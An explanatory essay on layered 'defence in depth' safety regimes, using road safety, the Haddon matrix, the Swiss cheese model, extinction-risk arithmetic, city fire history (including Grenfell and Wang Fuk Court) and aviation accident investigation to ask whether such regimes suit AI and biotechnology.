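# Layered safety regimes for new technologies, and whether they suit AI and biotechnology

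## What a layered safety regime is and how its layers combine

A layered safety regime, also called defence in depth, is a set of imperfect measures arranged so that harm occurs only if several fail together. Most cities protect themselves against fire this way, with building codes, smoke alarms, sprinklers and a fire brigade. Airlines and nuclear power stations also have layered regimes. In *No silver bullet*, a January 2026 essay on the blog The Roots of Progress, the writer Jason Crawford argues that hardly any risk has a single solution and that people have made dangerous technologies safe by combining many partial measures. Crawford expects safety in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology to come the same way, "gradually, incrementally, through multiple layers of defense".

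The claim is partly historical and partly predictive. To support the historical part, Crawford describes at length how cities stopped burning down and lists road safety measures, including seat belts, crumple zones, traffic lights, driver's education and campaigns against drunk driving. These technologies all became safer, so they are good evidence that safe technologies tend to have many layers. They are weaker evidence that adding layers will make any given technology safe, because a technology that gained layers but stayed dangerous would not be among the examples. Crawford also grants that some disasters may be too large to learn from. Whether the prediction holds therefore depends on how the layers work together, which a list of measures does not show.

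A layer is a measure, or group of measures, that can stop or reduce a harm by itself. Layers act at different times. Prevention makes a harmful event less likely to begin, response detects and limits the event once it has begun, and resilience is the capacity to survive and recover from a harm that prevention and response did not stop. Layers can also be technical or social. Technical measures are safeguards built into devices, materials, organisms or software, while social measures, such as law, insurance, training, inspection or professional norms, work through people and institutions. Crawford holds that safety needs both prevention and "cure", and both technical and social solutions.

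A regime is incremental if people build it step by step, adding or revising measures as they learn from experience, rather than designing a complete solution in advance. Many layered regimes developed this way, but being layered and being incremental are separate properties, since engineers can also design several layers before the first accident.

### Road injuries and the Haddon matrix

Road safety shows most clearly how safety measures can be classified by both timing and kind. William Haddon was a physician and engineer and, according to Iowa DOT's *Sample Haddon Matrix Applied to Motor Vehicle Crashes*, the first director of the US road safety agency. In a late-1960s paper, *The Pre-Crash, Crash, and Post-Crash Parts of the Highway Safety Problem*, he reported that American roads saw more than a thousand deaths a week and more than ten thousand injuries a day. Haddon thought most people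 at the time defined the task far too narrowly, as preventing crashes.

The argument went back to Hugh De Haven, a pilot who had survived a serious crash in the First World War and wondered why others had died in milder ones. In 1942 he published an analysis of workmen who had survived falls of up to 150 feet. Later researchers confirmed that people can survive most of the impacts that were then fatal on the roads if something spreads and slows the blow. Designers can therefore work on preventing deaths even where nobody can prevent the crash. When some critics said crashes were too rare to design for, Haddon estimated that at least one car in five would, before it was scrapped, be in a crash that injured someone against its interior.

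Haddon divided the problem into three phases, before, during and after the crash. In 1972, he made these phases the rows of a table, known as the Haddon matrix, with columns for the person, the vehicle and the surroundings (Watson, 2014). *A life course approach to injury prevention* (Hosking, Ameratunga and colleagues, 2011) gives a version for car crashes, and the table below combines entries from it with some of Haddon's own.

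| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Driving skill and experience; sobriety | Good brakes; roadworthy condition | Driver licensing; speed limits; vehicle inspection |
| During the crash | Wearing a seat belt | Seat belts; airbags; steering column that absorbs energy | Barriers between the two halves of a divided road; laws that require belts |
| After the crash | Knowledge of first aid | Fuel tank that does not spill or burn | Ambulances; hospitals; rehabilitation |

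Good brakes are technical prevention, and licensing is social prevention. An airbag is a technical response, an ambulance service is mostly a social one, and rehabilitation is part of resilience. These categories can overlap. For example, a median barrier appears in the row for the crash itself because a car has already left its lane when it hits the barrier, but it also prevents the head-on collision that would have followed.

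The seat belt takes up three cells: the belt in the car, the habit of wearing it, and the law that enforces the habit. These are parts of one layer, which fails if the belt is missing or unworn, whatever the law requires. A long list of safety measures, Crawford's included, can therefore contain fewer layers than entries. This may be one reason why Haddon, according to Hosking and colleagues, preferred "passive" protection, which works without any action by the person at risk. An energy-absorbing steering column, for example, helps careless drivers as much as careful ones.

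Some layers can also be much weaker than others. Haddon cited a survey of 133 American cities and towns in which 38 percent had no agency in charge of setting up ambulance services, and fewer than 60 percent specified what first-aid equipment an ambulance should carry. Military personnel returning in the mid-1960s said publicly that a critically injured person had a better chance of surviving in a combat zone than on an American city street, according to *GIS and Injury Prevention and Control*. Haddon guessed that tens of thousands of people died each year because of poor emergency care.

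Travelwest's *Kinetic Energy Management, Haddon's Matrix, and Road Safety* gives an estimate of 328,551 lives saved by US vehicle safety standards between 1960 and 2002. The figure is less certain than it looks, because it depends on a judgement about how many people would have died without the standards. It also covers only the vehicle column, so it doesn't measure everything the broader approach achieved. The recent totals are firmer. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated 36,640 road deaths for 2025, or about 700 a week, in its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026). NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) ranks the resulting rate, 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, as the second lowest since the record began in 1975. The regime has made driving much safer, but it still allows a number of deaths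 that few people would accept from a new technology.

People have used the matrix for much more than cars. *A Systematic Analytic Approach to Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Planning* applies it to influenza, with rows for the prevention, containment and treatment of an outbreak, and notes that Haddon had used it for polio. The matrix helps planners find empty cells, but it doesn't help them decide how much a new measure would reduce the total risk, which requires working with probabilities.

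### How the layers multiply

The best-known picture of how layers combine comes from the psychologist James Reason, who compares each layer of defence to a slice of Swiss cheese with holes that keep opening, closing and moving (*Human error*, 2000). A hole in one slice usually does no harm because other slices lie behind it, but an accident happens when the holes in many slices briefly line up. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee, 2020) recounts that Reason developed the model over about ten years, directly influenced by John Wreathall.

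Three researchers at Oxford put the same idea into a formula, for the most extreme harm there is. In *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg write the probability that a given risk will cause human extinction within some period as

p = c × g × e

Here c is the probability that the risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that a catastrophe, once begun, gets past response and becomes global, and e is the probability that a global catastrophe gets past resilience and ends in extinction. The same structure fits smaller harms if one changes the stages. For a driver, c could be the chance of a crash, g the chance of serious injury in a crash, and e the chance that a serious injury is fatal.

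Halving any one factor halves the total risk, however large or small that factor was to begin with. If c falls to c/2, for example, the product becomes (c/2) × g × e, which is p/2, and halving g or e gives the same result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore conclude that planners should compare relative changes and look for the factor they can halve the most times for their money.

Absolute changes are a poor guide to how much the total risk falls. Suppose c is 20 percent, g is 10 percent and e is 5 percent, so that p is 0.1 percent. Cutting c by five percentage points reduces the total risk by a quarter, while the same cut to g halves it and the same cut to e eliminates it. But cutting five points from e will be much harder than cutting them from c, so the number of affordable halvings is a better measure.

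A large budget is usually better spread across the layers than spent entirely on the one where halving the risk is cheapest, because the cheap improvements in any layer run out. Suppose that in each of three layers the first halving costs 1 million dollars, the next 2 million and the one after that 4 million. Spending 9 million on prevention alone pays for three halvings, which reduce the risk to an eighth. Splitting the same sum evenly pays for two halvings in each layer, six altogether, which reduce the risk to a sixty-fourth.

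A small budget can reverse the advice to spread spending across layers. If the next two halvings in prevention cost 1 million and 2 million, and the cheapest halving in any other layer costs 3 million, then a budget of 3 million is best spent entirely on prevention. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues likewise say that defence in depth tends to be the best policy only for those who can spend a relatively large amount in total. Some layers are also not worth funding. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the catastrophe is almost certain to become global whatever anyone does, so g is close to 1 and hard to reduce. Money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and on securing food supplies for after an impact.

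They acknowledge that the analysis covers how to divide money between layers of defence against one risk, but not between different risks. They also acknowledge that it ignores interactions between layers and between risks. Travel restrictions during a pandemic, for example, strengthen the response but may slow research on a treatment, and so weaken resilience. Ignoring interactions matters for the halving rule, since halving g halves the total only if c and e stay the same.

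Outside events can also remove a layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues trace the deadliest accident in aviation history, a runway collision between two airliners, to a terrorist attack at a different airport. The attack diverted flights, and the resulting congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing aircraft off the route used for take-off. A planner who looked only at the runway and its rules would have had no reason to expect that layer to fail.

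### Shared failures

Layers are independent if the failure of one does not make another more likely to fail. A common-cause failure is a single event or flaw that defeats several layers at once. It is easy to underestimate how much independence matters, so a small calculation helps.

If three layers each miss 10 percent of threats and fail independently, 0.1 percent of threats get through all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). If instead a tenth of each layer's failures have a cause common to all three, that shared cause alone lets 1 percent of threats through. The other 9 percent that each layer misses get through only if all three layers happen to miss the same threat, which adds 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07 percent. The total is about 1.1 percent, roughly eleven times as much as with independent layers. Testing one layer at a time would not show the difference, because each layer still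 misses 10 percent of threats.

The gap widens as the number of layers grows:

| Number of layers | Gets through if layers are independent | Gets through if a tenth of failures are common to all |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.00% |

Each added layer cuts the risk by nine-tenths if the layers are independent, but with the common cause the risk never falls below 1 percent, and layers after the third barely reduce it. Halving the risk from the common cause would lower the three-layer figure from 1.1 to about 0.6 percent. Past a certain point, money is therefore better spent on finding what the layers have in common than on adding more of the same sort, which may make a regime look stronger each year but hardly any safer.

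The formula p = c × g × e is still correct, because its factors are conditional. The factor g applies only to threats that have already got past prevention, and e only to those that have also got past response. In the example with the common cause, the first layer misses 10 percent of threats, the second misses 18 percent of those that reach it, and the third misses 59 percent of those that reach it. It is a mistake to measure each layer separately, find that each misses 10 percent, and multiply those figures, because threats that get past one layer are not a representative sample of all threats and are often the ones best able to get past the next.

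Steering columns and seat belts are probably an example of safety layers that overlap. Haddon quoted preliminary research in which energy-absorbing steering columns cut deaths and injuries among drivers by 70 to 80 percent, and Swedish research in which belts that hold the upper body cut deaths by as much as 80 percent. Multiplying the remaining risks would suggest that, of the drivers who would have died without either device, only about one in twenty would still die. The true figure must be higher, because both devices protect the chest in the same kind of crash. The belt already saves many of the drivers whom the column would save, and neither does much for someone hit hard from the side. Drunkenness can also weaken two layers at once, because a drunk driver is more likely to crash and perhaps less likely to have fastened the belt.

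In organisations, the common cause is often a decision made long before the accident by designers, managers or writers of procedures. Reason calls the weaknesses these decisions create latent conditions, and they can go unnoticed for years. Understaffing is a typical example. It tires operators, delays maintenance and shortens inspections, which weakens three layers that appear to be separate. The people operating a system can also weaken several layers, and do so faster. Reason recounts that the operators at Chernobyl switched off one safety system after another.

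This is a better reason to follow Crawford's advice to mix technical and social measures than variety for its own sake. A sprinkler and a building inspector are unlikely to fail for the same reason, while two sprinklers from the same factory may well. The benefit shrinks if one company installs the sprinkler and pays the inspector while short of money, because the shortage could weaken both.

### Attackers who look for the gaps

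The threats so far have been accidents, with causes such as sparks and worn brakes. Reason's picture suits these well. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* says it draws attention "to randomness, as opposed to deliberate action". A person who wants to cause harm searches for the holes, so the 0.1 percent calculated above for three independent layers no longer describes the danger.

A layered safety regime can be compared to a lock with three numbered wheels. Each wheel has ten positions, one of them right, so a random setting opens the lock one time in a thousand. This corresponds to all the layers failing by chance. A thief, however, can go through the settings one by one and needs at most a thousand tries. If the thief can also feel when each wheel is in the right position, thirty tries are enough, ten for each wheel. The wheels are still independent, but the thief can repeat the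 attempt and learn about each wheel separately. Once the right setting is known, it works every time for anyone who hears of it.

Attackers can also create the common cause themselves. They can steal a password that opens several systems, bribe the one person who supervises them all, or strike on a night when the response team is busy elsewhere. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that resilience can be targeted too, since someone who wants nobody to survive may anticipate the plans for survival and work around them. For example, shelters that would work well against an asteroid might fail if an attacker knows their location.

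Defenders can limit the number of attempts, make each one take more resources, raise the alarm after a few failures, hide which layer stopped an attempt, and change the settings from time to time. Most of these measures depend on detecting failed attempts, even when they cause no harm. Whether the measures can bring an attacker's odds of success back down to near the figure for chance failure depends on the case. Some fires and crashes are deliberate, but most fires, crashes and reactor accidents are not. Layered safety has therefore mostly proved itself against chance failures, and its record carries over less easily to engineered pathogens and cyberattacks.

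### What to establish about each technology

Testing Crawford's prediction on a particular technology first requires identifying its layers. This means counting the measures that could stop or reduce the harm by themselves, and counting the seat belt once. The next step is to determine how independent the layers were, which is harder because common causes of failure seldom show until there is an accident. Descriptions of a regime by the people who run it are not much help here. It is better to look at whether the other layers held when one failed.

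A response does little good if it arrives late. The response delay is the time from the start of a harmful event to effective action against it. Its importance depends on how much the harm grows in that time, so the same delay can be tolerable for one technology and ruinous for another. A car crash is over in a second and spreads no further, so a slow ambulance endangers only the people in that car. By contrast, a harm that doubles every day is about a thousand times larger after ten days.

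An incremental regime also needs small failures to learn from. Some of the most useful are near misses, which could have caused serious harm but did not. Reason counts them among the "free lessons", but says people must be willing to report them. In Reason's account, the lack of any such reporting culture in the Soviet Union contributed crucially to the Chernobyl disaster. American roads provided plenty of evidence, with over four million injuries a year in Haddon's time, but a technology whose first serious failure is also its largest provides almost none.

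The halving rule assumes a single budget that someone can move freely between layers, but real regimes seldom have one. Car buyers pay for seat belts, highway departments pay for barriers, and towns pay for ambulances, though Haddon's survey suggests that for a long time towns did not. A layer can therefore go unbuilt even when it is the cheapest way to halve the risk, if the people who would pay for it gain little from it.

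## City fires: many partial measures over two centuries

Until the end of the nineteenth century, fires regularly destroyed whole districts of cities. Crawford's history of fire safety on The Roots of Progress lists many of them, including London in 1135, 1212 and 1666, Boston four times between 1711 and 1872, and Chicago in 1871. Today a serious fire in a rich city usually stays inside one building. Inventors, insurers, city governments and fire brigades achieved this by adding measures one at a time, most of them in the last two centuries. The measures interrupt a fire at different points as it grows.

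### From first flame to burning district

Before electricity, people in cities lit their rooms with candles, oil or gas and burned wood or coal for heat. They often kept the fire burning overnight, because lighting a new one was hard before matches. Medieval towns ordered residents to cover their fires at night, and the word "curfew" comes from the French for "cover the fire". People at the time blamed Copenhagen's great fire of 1728 on a knocked-over candle. Electric light and heating eventually replaced most of these flames.

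Wooden cities gave fires plenty of fuel. Daniel Defoe wrote that London's buildings before 1666 looked "as if they had been formed to make one general Bonfire". After that year's fire, Charles II ordered Londoners to rebuild in brick or stone, with main streets wide enough to keep a fire on one side from reaching the other. *A Review of Sociological Issues in Fire Safety Regulation* (Spinardi, Bisby and Torero, 2016) recounts that the Rebuilding of London Act also set the thickness of walls for each type of building. Crawford thinks removing fuel is far more robust than removing sparks, which is like lining up dominoes and trying to make sure nobody ever tips the first.

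Fire grows as a chain reaction, so minutes matter. For centuries, watchmen who saw a fire had to run, shout or ring bells. The telegraph and then the telephone carried the alarm faster, and smoke detectors removed the need for anyone to notice the fire. In an automatic sprinkler, heat breaks a small seal in a ceiling pipe and releases water over the fire, so detection and response happen almost together.

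Firefighters needed large amounts of water, and a line of people passing buckets could deliver very little. Hoses let crews get close enough to wet the base of the fire, steam pumps threw water to higher floors, and hydrants replaced ponds, which had no pressure and clogged the intake with debris. City water systems built for daily use were often too weak, so engineers had to enlarge them. The crews also improved. Many early volunteers had no training, and Crawford mentions a story of two rival teams that got into a fist fight at a fire.

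| Stage | Measure | Early date |
|---|---|---|
| First flame | Rules on covering fires at night | Middle Ages |
| First flame | Public electricity supply for lighting | 1880s |
| First flame | Insurers' laboratory for testing electrical products | 1894 |
| Spread | Law requiring brick or stone | London, 1666 |
| Alarm | Telegraph fire alarm | Boston, 1852 |
| Alarm | Emergency number 911 | United States, 1968 |
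| Alarm | Smoke alarms in most homes | Britain, between 1988 and 2011 |
| Fighting the fire | Fire hose | Late 1600s |
| Fighting the fire | Paid city brigade with a steam pump | Cincinnati, 1853 |
| Fighting the fire | Practical automatic sprinkler | 1874 |
| Escape | Modern rules on exits and interiors | After fires in 1903 and 1911 |

Smoke alarms reached ordinary homes more than three hundred years after the first hose. As with the seat belt, the list contains fewer layers than entries. A pump, a hose, a hydrant and a crew are parts of one layer because none of them puts out a fire alone. The alarm belongs to the same layer because someone has to call the brigade. A sprinkler is more independent, but it may draw on the same water mains as the hydrants. In 1923 an earthquake in Tokyo started fires across a largely wooden city by overturning cooking fires, and it crippled the response by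 breaking the mains.

### Why insurers paid for testing

Electricity made fires more likely at first, because much of the early wiring and equipment was shoddy. Fire insurers responded by backing Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which the electrical inspector William Merrill set up in Chicago in 1894. UL tests products against published standards and lets those that pass carry its label. According to Crawford, buyers came to value that label highly.

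The insurers had good reason to pay for testing. When bad insulation burned down a customer's house, the insurer paid for the damage, while the manufacturer who had saved money on the insulation lost nothing. The customer could not see the defect. Insurers could in principle have charged more for dangerous buildings, but they needed to know which ones were dangerous, and the wiring was behind the walls. A label gave them that information cheaply. Sharing one laboratory also made sense, because an insurer that tested wires by itself would have paid the whole cost while its competitors got most of the benefit.

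An insurer can survive many separate house fires because premiums from other houses cover the claims, but a burning district produces thousands of claims in a night. The Chicago fire of 1871 bankrupted dozens of insurance companies. Any measure that kept fires small and separate therefore also protected insurers.

Haddon's survey of ambulance services illustrated that nobody builds a layer if those who would pay for it gain little. Insurance solves this problem only in part, because competition pushes premiums down once fires become rarer, so insurers don't keep all the gain from safety. A fire policy on a building also doesn't cover the lives of the people inside, so insurers probably had less reason to care about exits than about wiring.

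Testing seems to have worked well against the hazard it targeted. Crawford writes that arson now causes more fires than electronics or appliances do. Spinardi and colleagues, however, report that cooking appliances are still the largest cause of fires in British homes, and that only about 12 percent of home fires there are deliberate. They may be counting different things, since a cooking fire often has more to do with the cook's behavior, which a laboratory can't test, than with a fault in the cooker.

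### Two fires that changed the rules on escape

By the early 1900s, advanced countries had mostly stopped fires from spreading over many blocks. Two disasters showed how little this helped people inside the building where a fire began.

The Iroquois Theatre in Chicago was new, and its owners advertised it as fireproof. On 30 December 1903 a stage light set fire to a drape during a crowded matinee, and the safety curtain that should have sealed off the stage jammed partway down. Staff had locked some exits, curtains hid others, and some doors opened inwards. About 600 people died. In New York on 25 March 1911, fire broke out in the Triangle Shirtwaist Company's factory, on the top three floors of a ten-storey building. One of the ninth-floor doors was locked, the fire escape collapsed, and the fire brigade's ladders reached only to about the sixth floor. The fire killed 146 workers.

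Both buildings survived and went back into use. Their walls withstood the fires as intended, but the contents burned and the people inside had no way out.

The fires showed that a building needs enough exits for everyone to get out, and that its doors must stay unlocked and open outwards, because a crowd pressing on an inward-opening door holds it shut. The structure needs to resist fire, and so do the furniture, curtains and wall coverings. These lessons were simple, but turning them into rules took years. New York State set up a commission on factory conditions within months of the Triangle fire and passed a series of laws over the next few years. The National Fire Protection Association, a standards body that insurers had helped to found, formed a committee on safety to life in 1913 and published its first general code on exits in 1927, twenty-four years after the Iroquois fire.

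Fire codes elsewhere also grew piecemeal, in response to successive disasters. Spinardi and colleagues give the example of a rule that people must be able to leave within two and a half minutes. The figure is traditionally said to be the time an orchestra took to play the national anthem during a fire at an Edinburgh theatre in 1911. They add that many rules with similar origins have since proved useful and defensible. This is a point in favour of incremental safety, because it shows that a rule can work before anyone fully understands why.

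### How much each layer contributed

Fire deaths have fallen substantially in recent decades. Spinardi and colleagues cite official figures of 967 deaths in the United Kingdom in 1985–86, the highest in the period, and 322 in 2013–14, the lowest for fifty years. In the United States, deaths in home fires fell from a peak of 6,015 in 1978 to 2,745 in 2014. Measuring from a peak exaggerates the trend somewhat, but the choice of starting year can't account for a fall of two-thirds in the United Kingdom and more than half in the United States.

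The evidence is clearest for smoke alarms. The share of British households with one rose from 8 percent in 1988 to 88 percent in 2011. In 2013–14, there were 4 deaths for every 1,000 fires that an alarm detected and 8 for every 1,000 that no alarm detected. American data also show that the death rate is about half as high in homes with a working alarm as in homes without one.

By a rough calculation, alarms could explain about half of the British fall in deaths. This assumes that alarms themselves halve the death rate, that they always work, and that homes with and without them have fires equally often. With alarms in 8 percent of homes, there would be about 7.7 deaths per 1,000 fires. With alarms in 88 percent, there would be about 4.5, a fall of 42 percent. Total deaths fell by 67 percent over a slightly longer period, so other changes would have had to cut the remaining deaths by a further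 43 percent.

The assumptions may well be wrong. People who fit an alarm and replace its battery are probably more careful in other ways, which would make alarms look more effective than they are. Of 138 people who died in Scottish fires over three years, 44 had suspected alcohol or drug use, and someone very drunk may not maintain an alarm or wake up to it. There is also a bias against alarms, because if one goes off early enough for the resident to put out a burning pan, nobody calls the brigade and the fire isn't recorded.

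Sprinklers are harder to judge. The cost-benefit studies that Spinardi and colleagues review generally assume that sprinklers reduce casualties by keeping fires small, and their results depend on the assumed costs and value of a life. A report for the Welsh Government concluded that sprinklers in all new homes would not be worth the money, while an earlier study in New Zealand found home sprinklers generally cost-effective. Neither study establishes how many lives sprinklers save. That number depends partly on what other protection a home has, since a sprinkler adds less if a smoke alarm has already woken everyone.

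Some of the fall had little to do with safety policy. Fires from chip pans, the open pans of hot fat in which many Britons fried potatoes, fell by more than 75 percent in the ten years to 2011–12, because people switched to chips they could cook in the oven. The switch probably reduced deaths less than it reduced fires, as all cooking fires caused only 30 of the 322 deaths in 2013–14. Cigarettes caused over a third of deaths in home fires that year, so the decline of smoking in Britain probably saved more lives.

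Wealth is the hardest factor to separate from the rest. In American cities, the districts with the lowest incomes have the most fires, and other factors linked with fire, such as education and home ownership, are closely tied to income. Richer people can buy safer heating and live in better-maintained buildings. But much of what wealth buys is the safety layers themselves, including brick walls, water mains and full-time brigades. Wealth and the safety regime are therefore not rival explanations, and comparing rich districts with poor ones can't show what either would have done without the other.

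The national figures above begin too late to measure the effects of hydrants or brick. The best evidence for what ended the great city fires is timing. Large fires had become rare in advanced countries by the early 1900s, though Baltimore burned in 1904 and Atlanta in 1917. As late as 1920, only about a third of American homes had electricity, and although the share was higher in cities, a great many city families still used open flames. The end of open flames is therefore unlikely to be the main reason districts stopped burning. Better construction, water supply and fire brigades contributed more, but cities adopted them in the same decades, often in response to the same fires, so no one can say with much confidence how much each contributed.

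### Grenfell Tower

Four-fifths of British fire deaths in 2013–14 happened in homes, and only 17 people died in other buildings. The next large fire disaster was also in homes, in a tower block whose layers of fire protection had seemed adequate on paper.

Designers of British tower blocks relied on walls and floors to hold a fire inside the flat where it started. If the fire stays there, the other residents are safer in their own flats than on a smoky staircase, so the standard advice was to stay put, and towers could be built with a single staircase. At Grenfell Tower in west London, a refurbishment had covered the outside with panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily. On 14 June 2017 a kitchen fire spread out of a window, up the panels and into other flats, killing 72 people.

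In 2019, the public inquiry found that the panels were the "principal reason" the flames rose so fast (Fox, *What has the final Grenfell report concluded about the construction industry?*). The panels undermined more than one layer of protection. Once the fire could spread around the walls and floors, the advice to stay put became dangerous, and residents who followed it lost time they needed to escape by the only staircase. The fire brigade's plans assumed that walls and floors would contain a fire, and the inquiry also blamed the fire service's lack of strategy.

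The layers that should have kept such panels off the building had failed years earlier. According to the BBC's *Grenfell's 'path to disaster' that led to 72 deaths*, the inquiry found "systematic dishonesty" among manufacturers, one of which had deliberately concealed the fire risks of its cladding. It also found that governments had disregarded concerns about the industry. Testing protects people only if manufacturers report the results honestly or someone else checks them.

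Punishment over the Grenfell fire should deter the next dishonest seller, but it has been slow. Police asked prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges only in September 2026, according to The Star's *UK police ask prosecutors to consider manslaughter charges over Grenfell fire* (2026). Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people* reports that the police files cover 54 people and 20 companies, and that prosecutors have promised decisions by the tenth anniversary of the fire.

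### Wang Fuk Court

On 26 November 2025, a fire spread through seven 31-storey blocks at Wang Fuk Court, a Hong Kong housing complex under renovation, and killed 168 people. A judge-led committee published its findings on 29 October 2026 and concluded that a cigarette had probably started the fire, according to The Straits Times' *Hong Kong leader John Lee apologises for deadly Tai Po fire* (2026).

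The fire began small, on a flat roof littered with building waste, according to *It could send several hundred people to their deaths* (Apps, 2026). One camera recorded faint smoke at 2.33 pm, and at 2.42 pm another picked up a man shouting to ask who had been smoking and set things alight. A member of the public made the first emergency call at about 2.50 pm. At around 2.58 pm the scaffolding netting caught fire, and flames reached the roof in less than a minute, climbing at up to 10 metres a second, compared with about 8 metres a minute at Grenfell.

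An investigator agreed at the hearings that an earlier call could have helped the firefighters, The Standard reports in *Wang Fuk Court fire spread four floors in two minutes inquiry hears*. Several people near the cameras had instead spent three or four minutes apparently arguing about who was to blame, according to *香港宏福苑火灾627页报告* (吴, 2026), a Chinese-language article on the committee lawyers' closing document. After the netting caught fire, no brigade could have kept the blaze small.

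The table below shows the condition of each safeguard. It draws mainly on the committee's findings, as reported in AsiaOne's *Hong Kong's housing minister resigns after fire investigation finds inadequate oversight* (2026), with details from Apps and 吴.

| Safeguard | Condition at Wang Fuk Court |
|---|---|
| Preventing ignition | Workers smoked on the scaffolding, above cardboard and other waste |
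| Limiting spread | Some scaffolding nets had no fire retardant; foam boards covered the windows |
| Alarm | With the system shut down, bells rang in time in only two of the seven blocks |
| Seeing the danger | The foam boards blocked residents' view of the fire |
| Escape | Openings that workers had made in the stair windows let in smoke |
| Inspection | Officials told contractors in advance when they would visit |

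Most of the deaths came from smoke. The same renovation had brought in the smokers and the fuel and made the holes in the staircases, and the foam boards alone weakened two of the first five safeguards. Those five were therefore less independent than they would have looked on a plan.

Inspection should have caught the failures of the other safeguards. Residents complained about the fire hazards for more than a year, but the committee found that no department took effective responsibility for them. Officials did not properly investigate the foam boards or test whether the nets were fire-retardant. Registered professionals who had done no real work signed official forms for a fee.

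Victor Dawes, the committee's lead lawyer, had told its first hearing that nearly every fire safety measure "completely failed" because of human error (Shi, 2026, *Hearing uncovers evidence about Tai Po blaze*). "Human error" is too mild for what came out later. By July, Dawes was describing faked inspections and a government that relied on an honour system (ABC News, 2026, *Substandard work and evasion of oversight helped fuel deadly Hong Kong fire*). The government's lawyer argued at the same round of hearings that some contractors and professionals had abused a mechanism meant to protect the public, and that it would be unfair to call the departments the instigators of the fire. The committee largely accepted both points. It named the consultant and the main contractor as the chief culprits, but held that their deception had worked "because the regulators' own practices enabled it".

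The fire was probably an accident, but the inspectors still faced people who were trying to evade them. Saving money on cheaper netting is enough of a motive, even if nobody wants a fire. An inspection that depends on the contractor's honesty is hardly a separate layer, because a contractor dishonest enough to install bad netting will also sign a false form.

Hong Kong's rules had a second weakness, which would have remained even if the contractors had been honest. University experts told the hearings that the city's building regulations deal largely with fires that start indoors, while this one started outside, according to Wong (2026), in *Wang Fuk Court fire result of ‘systemic failure’ in policy*. Grenfell had shown eight years earlier how much damage a fire can do by climbing the outside of a tower, but a regime that learns from its own disasters does not necessarily learn from those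 elsewhere.

Despite these failures, the regime's layers must usually work well enough, because Wang Fuk Court was Hong Kong's deadliest fire since 1948 in a city full of residential towers. The government now plans to make bid rigging in construction a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison. One of the faults the committee criticised would be much easier to correct, since inspectors could stop announcing their visits.

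## Air travel: learning from accidents and near misses

Aviation is much better than fire safety at carrying a lesson from one country to another. After a serious crash, investigators look for the causes, and airlines all over the world may have to change their aircraft, training or procedures. This process is a layer of safety that guards against the next accident of the same kind by closing holes in the other layers.

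Aviators were learning from accidents before there were airlines. Otto Lilienthal, a German who had made many successful glides, lost control of his glider in 1896, fell and broke his neck. According to The Roots of Progress' *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, his death prompted Wilbur and Orville Wright to take up flying themselves, and they decided to solve the problem of control before adding a motor. They tested gliders for years, sometimes from the ground like kites, and when they went up they stayed low over soft sand. Most of their early failures were small enough to learn from, but Orville later crashed at a demonstration, killing his passenger, the army officer Thomas Selfridge.

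### How one crash changes a whole fleet

Airlines can't make crashes less dangerous by flying low over soft ground, so they have to learn from each other's accidents as well as their own. This process has four steps: someone reports an accident or near miss, an independent body investigates it, a regulator requires a fix, and every operator adopts it. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) makes the rules. The NTSB can only recommend fixes, so the process can stall if the FAA doesn't act.

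The FAA also approves aircraft designs and runs air traffic control, so its own decisions can help cause an accident. An investigator who worked for the FAA would then have to criticise an employer. Investigators also keep their work separate from assigning blame, because people who expect punishment say less. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on international aviation, makes prevention the sole purpose of an investigation, and US law keeps NTSB reports out of lawsuits for damages. The separation is not perfect, since the NTSB still has to name a probable cause, which may be something a pilot did.

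### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, heavy snow at Washington National Airport forced Trans World Airlines Flight 514 to divert to nearby Dulles Airport. The flight was still 44 miles out when a controller cleared it for the approach. The crew took this as permission to descend to 1,800 feet, although the minimum for that stretch was 3,400 feet. According to the FAA's *Boeing 727-231*, the captain noticed the higher figure during the descent, but the crew decided that the clearance overrode it. The aircraft hit a mountain about 25 miles from Dulles, killing all 92 people on board.

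The crew believed that the controller was following them on radar and would have given them a height limit if they needed one, while the controller believed that the crew were responsible for staying clear of the ground. As a result, neither provided the layer of protection that the other was relying on.

Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountaintop. That airline warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). The table below combines NASA's dates with others from the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the NTSB report on the accident and an NTSB letter of 1975.

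| Date | Event | Time from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-October 1974 | Another crew narrowly misses the mountain | 6 weeks before |
| 1 December 1974 | Flight 514 crashes | |
| 30 April 1975 | FAA starts a voluntary reporting programme | 5 months |
| 15 August 1975 | FAA and NASA agree that NASA will handle the reports | 8½ months |
| 26 November 1975 | NTSB adopts its final report | Just under 12 months |
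| 1 December 1975 | Deadline for airlines to fit ground proximity warning systems | 12 months |
| 15 April 1976 | NASA's reporting system begins operating | 16½ months |

A ground proximity warning system measures an aircraft's height above the ground by radio and sounds a spoken warning if that height is shrinking too fast. The FAA ordered it for the whole airline fleet before the NTSB had finished its report. It could act so quickly partly because the engineer Donald Bateman had already developed the device. The FAA also told controllers to state height limits during such approaches and gave them an automatic alert for aircraft that strayed from their expected altitude.

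According to the FAA, the warning system and its successor helped reduce crashes of this type from one in every three million flights to less than one in 20 million. With 33 million jet departures, as in 2025, the old rate would mean about eleven such crashes a year and the new rate fewer than two. Clearer charts and better control procedures must also have contributed to the decline.

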